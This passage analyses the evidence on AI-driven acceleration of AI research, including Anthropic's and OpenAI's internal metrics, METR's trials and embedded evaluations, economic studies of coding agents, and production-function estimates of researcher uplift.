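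On the index, 26% of the work in August 2026 was at the level where Claude leads, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. The Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by KSL, gives the starting point as 1% in March.

The 26% is compatible with Claude writing more than 80% of merged code. If a researcher chooses an experiment, has Claude write all the code and interprets the results, Claude may only have collaborated on the experiment, even though it wrote 100% of the code. The index covers more of the research process than a share of code does, but it measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude leads a task that used to take a person ten minutes, the index can rise even if researchers save little time.

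Anthropic also compared Claude's ratings with those of staff. Claude and staff agreed 59% of the time, while pairs of staff members agreed only 35% of the time. This can happen if individual ratings vary a lot and the model stays close to the most common answer. For example, if each staff member gives the most common rating for a task 59% of the time, and their other ratings almost never match, two staff members will agree about 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59 ≈ 0.35). A model that always gives the most common rating will agree with each of them 59% of the time. Anthropic's two numbers are therefore what one would expect from a model that follows the shared opinion of the staff very well.

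A much worse judge could produce the same numbers. If staff rated 59% of all tasks as collaboration, a judge that always answered "collaboration" would also agree with them 59% of the time. Claude's ratings vary, so it is not that bad a judge. But showing how good it is would require subtracting the agreement expected by chance, and checking separately whether staff agree with it about the tasks it rates as led by Claude.

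Even perfect agreement would show only that Claude applies the scale the way staff do. If staff overestimate how much AI contributes, a model that matches their ratings will overestimate it too. The 35% also shows that reasonable people disagree about where one level ends and the next begins, so the figure could be well below 26% under a stricter reading of "leads", or higher under a looser one.

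The increase since February, from less than 1% to 26%, is harder to dismiss. If the same judge applied the same standard to both months, most of its bias would affect both figures, and random disagreement would not produce so large a change. The main doubt is about the task list, which dates from July. Staff had already changed their work to make use of Claude by then, so the list may contain more of what Claude does well than a list from February would have. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027. His projection assumes that the remaining three quarters of the tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter.

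### Success rates that AI judges award

Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether Claude Code does what staff ask. The judge counts a session as successful if Claude Code clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

Under this definition, success depends partly on how the user behaves. An engineer who reads every line will find more to correct than one who trusts the agent, so the success rate can rise when people check less. Some mistakes also appear only after the session has ended. The rate can also hide progress, because people give better models harder problems. Anthropic limits this effect by sorting sessions into four levels of difficulty, but warns that a changing workload can still move the rates in the short term.

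A Claude judge might also be biased towards Claude's work. Anthropic tested for this in a separate experiment on 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A Claude judge that knew how the session had ended compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done, and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A judge that always favoured Claude would not have produced such a large difference. The experiment did not measure how accurate the judge of coding sessions is, but Anthropic could test that judge similarly by giving it sessions that people know to have failed.

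### OpenAI's figures on agent work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) combines AI ratings with measures of how much OpenAI's research organisation uses agents. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 figure as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured running time and called it effort. Since 3.1 eight-hour days are 24.8 hours, a researcher could almost reach that figure by running a single agent around the clock, even if it produced nothing useful.

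OpenAI also used a model to classify whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI defined by how long the task would take a person. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

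OpenAI counted those tasks as successes, but Anthropic does not count a session as a success if it needed a correction. If most of the interventions were corrections, more than half of OpenAI's successes on these longer tasks might have failed Anthropic's test, so comparing the two companies' success rates would be misleading. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If agents do worse when success is hard to check, OpenAI's published rates are too high for research as a whole.

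Some of OpenAI's other evidence doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of productivity. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those requests. One team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. These changes are good evidence that agents now do work that colleagues used to do, because researchers had no reason to stop asking for help just to improve a statistic. Among researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, which could account for part of the rise.

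OpenAI sorted the text its agents wrote using Epoch's list of research tasks and found that only a tiny fraction was high-level planning. This fits Anthropic's finding that no part of its research is fully autonomous, but the amount of text is a poor measure of planning, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than its individual measures suggest.

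### What evaluators inside the companies can check

Outsiders cannot rerate Anthropic's tasks or read OpenAI's sessions, so they must rely on the companies' accounts unless someone independent gets access. Anthropic said in September that it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access similar to that of its own risk teams, and have them monitor measures such as the R&D Automation Index. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. When METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic could still stop publication.

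METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that it also saw scores for internal models and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. With this access, evaluators can compare staff's claims with company records and check whether more people or more computing power would explain an increase that the company attributes to AI.

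METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) shortened this to Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding more convincing than if they had.

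Even with access, METR had to rely on judgment. It describes its estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration as a guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore know that METR's conclusions have stronger support than the published data provide, but they have to trust METR about what that support is.

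The evaluators have still been able to disagree with the company in public. METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If that scope includes records of agent sessions, an assessor could have people rate a random sample of them, including sessions whose outcome OpenAI's classifier could not determine.

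## Check felt speed against trials and work records

Staff and AI raters can only guess how long work would have taken without AI. In a randomised trial, researchers collect a list of tasks, randomly choose which ones people may do with AI, and record how long each takes. Nobody does the same task both ways, but with enough tasks the two groups contain a similar mix of easy and hard ones. If the average times then differ by more than chance would produce, AI is the likely cause. Surveys and ordinary work records don't ensure a similar mix, because people choose when to use AI and may choose tasks that would have gone quickly anyway.

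### METR's trial in early 2025

METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. They worked on open-source projects they knew well. On average, the developers had contributed to their projects for five years, and the projects contained 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

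For each task, the developer first forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided which condition applied. Developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, and had to work without generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so splitting one job into several smaller ones while using AI could not improve the result, as it can when researchers count pull requests.

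Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR estimated this with a regression:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. Because of the logarithms, b measures a proportional change, which converts to the 19%. Comparing average times directly gives a slowdown of 34%, but the regression corrects for the fact that the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Developers made those forecasts before the coin flip, so AI could not have influenced them.

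The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

Someone who takes 20% less time works 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.80), and someone who takes 19% more time works 0.84 times as fast (1 ÷ 1.19). The developers therefore overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's research staff overstated theirs by the same factor, the fourfold gain in the March 2026 poll would shrink to about 2.7-fold. But the factor comes from other people using much older tools, so it could be larger or smaller for Anthropic's staff.

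The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they had a good idea of which tasks would be long, but they misjudged how much AI would help. The slowdown also appears in the screen recordings. On the tasks with suitable recordings, it was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' reported times.

### Why AI may have slowed them down

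The developers could ignore AI whenever it didn't help, so permission to use it should not have slowed them down. The most direct explanation for the slowdown is that they kept using AI because they believed it was helping. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including this over-optimism.

The other four factors concern the work and the tools. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were big and complicated, and developers said that AI did worse in such code. AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as which odd-looking line had to stay to support older data. Its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an AI attempt before deleting it and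 writing the code by hand. In the recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it.

The evidence was mixed or missing for ten explanations. Some developers may have accepted slower work because it took less effort, which would fit with 69% continuing to use Cursor after the trial. Another possible explanation is lack of practice. The only developer known at publication to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work roughly 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had over 100 hours of experience, and AI had slowed them down. Including both developers moves the estimated effect for experienced users to about zero, which shows that a sample of 16 can establish little about any subgroup.

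The result applies to experts working on mature projects. Becker and colleagues contrast it with an earlier experiment in which developers wrote a basic web server from scratch and finished 56% faster with AI. Models had probably seen many programs like this in training, and the task required no knowledge of an existing project.

The tools in the trial are also long out of date. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out. One participant wrote soon afterwards, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that a slowdown was believable a few months earlier but much harder to believe with the newer models. The 19% slowdown is therefore very weak evidence about how AI affects developers now. The gap between how fast developers thought they were and how fast they actually were is more useful today, because it shows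 that experienced people can use a tool for weeks without noticing whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

### The follow-up, and why METR distrusts it

METR began a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks.

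AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). These figures correspond to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, respectively. Both intervals include zero, so on their own the results are compatible with no effect. Both speed gains are also far below the median of 3 times that people reported in METR's 2026 survey, although the survey covered different people and later tools.

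METR believes the true gain was probably larger than the trial shows, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers refused. Those who expected the most from AI had the most reason to refuse. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. This may also have happened on a smaller scale in the first trial, since the participant quoted above held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

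Some developers were less likely to finish a task they had submitted if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks in the group without AI, the average time for that group falls, and the comparison understates AI's advantage.

Coding agents also made time hard to record. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and 50 minutes on a second task while the agent runs. The first task took 10 minutes of the developer's time but an hour by the clock. If the developer logs an hour for the first task and 50 minutes for the second, the logged time adds up to 110 minutes for one hour of work.

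Other problems could push the estimate either way. Some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI. The time comparison misses a benefit if they used AI to write extra tests, and makes AI look more helpful than it was if they accepted worse code.

### How withheld tasks lower the estimate

In this invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 9 hours each and the other three to 1 hour each.

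| | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 100 | 66 | 34% |
| The seven tasks submitted | 70 | 63 | 10% |

If the developer withholds the three tasks on which AI helps most, even a perfectly run trial will show a reduction of only about 10%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair among the submitted tasks, but it can't reveal the effect on the withheld ones. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

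A few such tasks are enough to change METR's result considerably. The new developers' tasks took 4% less time with AI. Suppose that tasks like the one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI would have made up 10% of all their hours by hand, and that they withheld every one. The true reduction would then be 13%:

1 − (0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.13

If such tasks made up 30% of the hours, the true reduction would be 30%. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but it doesn't know how much AI would have helped on the missing tasks.

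Some of those tasks arguably don't belong in the estimate. Like the researcher's website, they may be work nobody would have done by hand, so counting all the hours saved on them would overstate the gain in value.

### Measuring speed when nobody wants to give up AI

METR has since tried two methods that don't ask anyone to work without AI. The first uses records of past work. METR took 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time people had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

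Selection works in the opposite direction here. The transcripts cover only tasks that staff chose to do with Claude Code, including the kind that trial participants held back. The savings on a whole week of work were therefore smaller than those figures suggest. The method also relies again on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI, this time from a model.

The latest trial is METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. It randomly assigned every participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

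Because the task is fixed, participants can't withhold tasks where AI helps most, and they have less reason to refuse to take part when both groups get a capable model. Counting active human time also avoids some of the confusion over agents that run in the background. But the 1.8 figure compares two models. Converting it to a speedup over working without AI would require multiplying it by the speedup from Opus 4.6 on the same task, which the pilot did not measure. Making a script faster is also unusually easy to score, so the gap between the models could differ in research where it takes more than a day to tell whether an idea has worked.

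### An experiment inside three companies

Companies can randomise access to a tool across whole groups of staff, which gives much larger samples than METR's. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined experiments in which three companies, in the course of normal business, gave a random subset of their developers an AI assistant that suggested code completions. Across 4,867 developers, those using the assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more.

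The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 46%. The estimate is imprecise even with thousands of developers because output varies so much from person to person. The experiments also used pull requests to count tasks, and developers with AI might divide the same work into more of them, a criticism Becker and colleagues make of several earlier studies. The assistant was an early autocomplete tool, much older than the tools in METR's first trial.

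### What changed for 100,000 developers on GitHub

Economists have turned to records of ordinary work to study newer tools. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects. They combined public activity with Microsoft's data on who used its GitHub Copilot tools, and identified users of rival agents from traces in public projects, such as the instruction files that Claude Code reads.

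Nobody assigned these developers to use AI, so the economists had to construct a comparison group. They matched each adopter with a similar developer who was active on the same date one year earlier and never adopted the tool. They compared how each person's activity changed relative to the preceding weeks. Using activity from a year earlier reduces the risk that developers in the comparison group were privately using AI.

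The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of code changes, smaller than a pull request, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users. Interactive agents work alongside the developer, as Claude Code usually does.

| Stage of the work | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
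| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

When autonomous agents, which work on a task without supervision and submit the result, are included, the three kinds of tool together lead to about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Wordier code can explain some of the jump in lines, but not why the effect shrinks further between commits and releases.

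The economists explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither is much use without the other. If output at one stage rises by a factor of A and human effort at the next stays the same, their best-fitting version gives:

gain at the next stage = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

With autocomplete, the number of lines changed rose by a factor of 3.28. The formula predicts that the number of files would rise by a factor of 1.54, and the observed factor was 1.51. Applied four more times, the formula predicts a factor of 1.09 for releases, and the observed factor was 1.10. Even if A were infinite, the gain at the next stage could not exceed a factor of 1.59, because people would still have to turn the code into something usable.

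That ceiling applies only if AI doesn't help with the later stages. For interactive agents, the formula predicts 58% more files, but the observed increase was 187%, so these agents must be doing more than writing lines of code. The bottleneck can move as AI takes over more stages, so the 30% for releases isn't necessarily a permanent limit.

The main risk of bias is that people may adopt a tool just when they are about to do a lot of coding. The economists tested for this by applying the same method to tools without AI. Activity rose only briefly when people subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, still made about 23% more commits months later. Docker may itself raise productivity, so the 23% may overstate the bias. Even so, it is much smaller than the 109% for interactive agents. It is larger than the 20% for releases, but the proper comparison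 there would be Docker's effect on releases.

The timing of the gains is also evidence that the effect is real. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits fell at first, levelled off, and then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. Since they had all started at about the same time, a better model explains the late jump more easily than practice does.

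The percentages can still mislead, because the economists calculated each developer's percentage change and then averaged them. In an example from the paper, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. The average change is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The 62% figure is probably a better guide to full-time professionals.

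The figure for releases leaves out anyone who had not released software in the weeks before adopting the tool, because the method requires a starting level above zero. If AI helped some of those people publish their first program, the estimate does not include those releases.

App stores provide a rough check on this. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month before the spring of 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps did not receive more ratings in total during their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The economists could not tell whether many of the additional apps are of little value or people have not found them yet.

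### The review bottleneck in 718 firms

Open-source developers decide for themselves what to release, but in a company other people usually have to approve the work first, and a product depends on many teams. Chen and Stratton followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 to find out whether coding gains raised the firms' output.

They used staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts coding agents in March and another in September. Between February and June, weekly pull requests rise from 100 to 130 at the first firm and from 100 to 110 at the second. The second firm had no agents yet, so its increase of 10 is an estimate of how much the first firm's would have risen without them. The remaining 20 are the estimated effect of the agents. "Staggered" means that firms adopt at different times, which allows many such comparisons.

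The method assumes the firms would have followed similar paths without AI. If a firm buys agents because it expects a busy year, the estimate will be too high. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which should have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. The estimate will be too low if engineers at the comparison firms already use AI on their own.

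After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier coding assistants had much smaller effects, and only a 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. Chen and Stratton measured output by counting completed projects and completed work items, which a firm closes once the code is in use. Both rose slightly, but neither change was statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase in output of more than 12% from agents. They also found no sign that work items had become bigger, which would hide a gain.

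Code review explains much of the gap. Suppose a firm's engineers submit 100 pull requests a week and each takes an hour to review. With agents, submissions rise by 23% to 123. If each review also takes 15% longer (an invented figure), reviewing them all takes 141 hours. With only 100 hours available, reviewers can finish just 87. Engineers can spend more time reviewing, but this uses up some of the time that AI saved them.

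The extra comments and revisions that Chen and Stratton found suggest that the code was less ready when it reached reviewers. A firm could relieve the review bottleneck with better code, automated checks or less scrutiny. The count of merged pull requests would rise in all three cases, but only the first two would be clear improvements.

### Comparing the designs

| Study | What it measures | Main result | Likely bias | Age of the AI tools |
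|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, first METR trial | Time per task | 19% more time | Covers experts on familiar projects; some withheld tasks | Early 2025 |
| METR, follow-up trial | Time per task | 18% less (returning), 4% less (new) | Too low, because keen AI users and high-gain tasks are missing | From August 2025 |
| METR, fixed-task pilot | Working time to reach a set performance | Newer model 1.8 times as fast as older | One easily scored task; no group without AI | 2026 |
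| Cui and colleagues | Tasks completed, counted as pull requests | 26% more | Too high if AI users split up their work | Early autocomplete |
| Demirer and colleagues | Code activity and releases | 180% more commits, 30% more releases | Too high if people adopt tools before busy periods | 2022 autocomplete; agents of 2025 and early 2026 |
| Chen and Stratton | Code activity and firm output | 30% more lines; at most 12% more output | Too low for individual users, because not everyone at a firm uses the tools | Up to March 2026 |

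The largest apparent conflict is between the two studies of work records, which estimate that agents increase lines of code by 741% and 30%. Much of the difference comes from how each study averages. The GitHub figure covers people who certainly used an agent and gives an occasional hobbyist the same weight as a full-time programmer. The other figure covers whole firms after they adopted agents, including engineers who rarely used them. Both studies still find a much smaller increase in finished software than in code.

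Trials and work records can differ without either being wrong. If a task takes just as long with an agent but the developer can do other work in the meantime, a trial that times tasks will show no speedup, while the work records will show more commits. A claim that staff work several times faster should therefore specify whether it refers to the time a task takes, the hours a person spends on it, or the amount of work finished.

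The age of the tools limits all of these comparisons. Anthropic's staff gave their fourfold estimate in March 2026, the month the records from the 718 firms end. Models have improved a lot since then, and the only study in the table that used newer models has no group working without AI.

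## Convert more code into an estimate of faster research

No trial has measured how much faster Anthropic's staff work with the models of 2026, but the amount of code they merge allows an indirect estimate. In July 2026, Kwa calculated what merging 8 times as many lines of code per person would imply about researchers' productivity. He concluded that coding agents alone had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, and gave 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. These are his own views, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Claude checked his mathematics, but no one else did.

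### The limit in Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If coding takes up a share β of a researcher's time and AI makes coding g times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − β + β ÷ g)

If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, an eightfold coding speedup cuts those 20 hours to 2.5. The other 20 hours don't change, so the week's work takes 22.5 hours and the overall speedup is 1.78. Even instant coding would leave 20 hours of other work, so the overall speedup can't exceed 2.

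The law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. Someone who works 1.78 times as fast with an unchanged mix produces 1.78 times as much code. With β at one half, no coding speedup could more than double the amount of code. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much, so they must now write far more code relative to their other work. The estimate depends on how much the additional code adds to their research.

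### Kwa's formula

Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a production function. Kwa begins with the simplest common one, called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

If the amount of other work stays the same and code grows by a factor of M, the researcher uplift U is:

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Each doubling of code multiplies research output by 1.41, and 8 times the code is three doublings. Extra code therefore always increases research output, but each additional line adds less than the one before. The exponent β equals the share of time spent coding because, in this model, people who divide their time optimally spend a fraction β of it on coding.

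Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily code can take the place of other work. A more general function, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), lets this vary through a number σ. When σ is 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is high, one can largely replace the other. A σ of 1 gives Cobb-Douglas again. In the CES version:

U = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

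When σ is 0, this formula becomes Amdahl's law. Kwa had no measurement of g or σ, so he worked out which pairs of values would lead researchers to produce 8 times as much code.

| σ | Coding speedup needed (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

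When σ is 0.5, extra code soon loses most of its value, so researchers shift their time to other work. Producing 8 times as much code then requires AI to make coding 23 times as fast, which also frees a lot of time for other work. When σ is 3, code replaces most other work and researchers code nearly all week, so coding only needs to be 4.2 times as fast. The coding speedup is therefore larger when extra code is worth less, and the two effects nearly cancel.

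They cancel this well only because M happens to be close to 7.39 (e²), where small changes in σ barely affect U. If code had risen 64-fold, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from about 3.8 to 17.

The estimate would also be much less certain if Anthropic had published an eightfold coding speedup instead of an eightfold rise in code. The same range of σ would then give uplifts from 2.2 to 4.5. Kwa prefers to start from the amount of code because it also reflects how people chose to spend their time, which is some evidence of how useful they find more code.

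Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, since a lower value would mean that the coding speedup is above 23x and that researchers spend less than 17% of their time coding. Anthropic could check this by asking staff what share of their week they spend coding. If it is about the same as before AI, σ is close to 1.

### How much depends on the share of time spent coding

Kwa used a β of 0.5 throughout because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, though he is very unsure of it. An error in β would carry through to the result. If researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, the uplift is 8^0.3, or 1.87. If they spent 70%, it is 4.29. The uplift exceeds 2 only when β exceeds one third, so Kwa's conclusion fails if coding used to take less than a third of researchers' time, even before we correct the eightfold figure.

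The right β also depends on whose time it describes. An engineer who maintains the systems for running experiments may have spent most of the week coding, while a scientist who plans and interprets experiments may have spent much less time on it. Anthropic's eightfold average covers everyone who merged code in the past year, so β should be an average over the same people, weighted by how much their work matters to research. Kwa notes that the effect on research would be smaller if most of the extra code came from staff outside research.

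### Correct for longer, less useful and easier code

The figure of 2.83 gives equal weight to lines merged in 2026 and lines from before 2025, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa checked this with METR's early 2025 trial, in which 10 developers had completed tasks both with and without AI. Their finished pull requests added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval), with a central estimate of 1.83 that Kwa calls "sketchy".

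Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives about 4.4 times as much code of the old kind. The table shows how this changes the uplift for different values of β.

| Share of time spent coding before AI (β) | Uplift with 8 times the code | Uplift with 4.4 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

With β at 0.5, the two ends of the confidence interval give uplifts of about 2.6 and 1.8, so we can't tell from the trial data whether the uplift exceeds 2. The tools in that trial are also old. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of 2, but says its effect could grow as AI gets faster, because researchers will no longer have time to read the code and won't notice how long it is.

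AI also speeds up some code more than other code. Kwa divided coding into low-stakes work, such as a quick chart, and high-stakes work, such as the code for a large experiment. He assumed that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, producing 8 times as much code requires a speedup of 22.6 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code. Much of the extra code is low-stakes, so the total value of the code rises only about 6.2 times, and the uplift falls to 2.49. For the divisions Kwa considers plausible, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08, almost exactly at the threshold.

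Some new code does things nobody needed, such as Kwa's example of redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. His formulas already include diminishing returns to extra code, but its value could fall faster than that. He thinks this unneeded code might be only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. Its value probably isn't zero, because most people get a speedup of less than 25 times on this kind of task. A task worth doing at that speed should be worth at least 1/25 as much, per hour it would take by hand, as the core code they would otherwise write.

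Another possibility is that researchers write code because they enjoy it. Suppose AI makes coding 5 times as fast, and a researcher who used to spend half the week on it now spends 80%. The amount of code rises 8-fold (5 × 1.6), but the time for other work falls from 50% of the week to 20%, or 0.4 times what it was. Cobb-Douglas then gives:

U = 8^0.5 × 0.4^0.5 ≈ 1.79

The researcher would have reached 2.24 by continuing to spend half the week on each. Kwa's method would give 2.83, because it assumes that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. He suspects that this error grows as AI becomes more useful, while wordiness is closer to a constant factor.

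Nate Rush, one of the researchers on METR's early trial, gives these problems more weight. In a comment that Kwa published with the note, Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush argued, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. A reader who replied to Kwa online similarly said that their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

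Other corrections raise the estimate. Kwa assumed that AI helps only with coding, which is too pessimistic for models that can search the literature and draft reports. If AI makes work outside coding 1.3 times as productive, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. The eightfold figure for code is an average for the second quarter of 2026, and extending the trend gives more than 10 times the code by the end of June.

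The calculation supports an uplift of around 2 to 3 for mid-2026, but it cannot show with any confidence that the uplift was above 2. Showing this would require knowing how researchers spent their time before AI and how much of the new code they use.

### From researcher uplift to R&D speedup

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. Kwa accounts for this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

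R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

The estimate holds computing power constant to isolate the effect of AI assistance, so the second term is 1. An uplift of 2.83 then gives an R&D speedup of 1.77. A speedup of 2 requires an uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thinks would be possible only if AI had automated more than 90% of coding.

The exponents are educated guesses. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt also considers a labour exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible. With 0.7, an uplift of 2.83 gives an R&D speedup of 2.1. With 0.3, the same uplift gives a speedup of only 1.4, and doubling the speed of R&D would take an uplift of 10.

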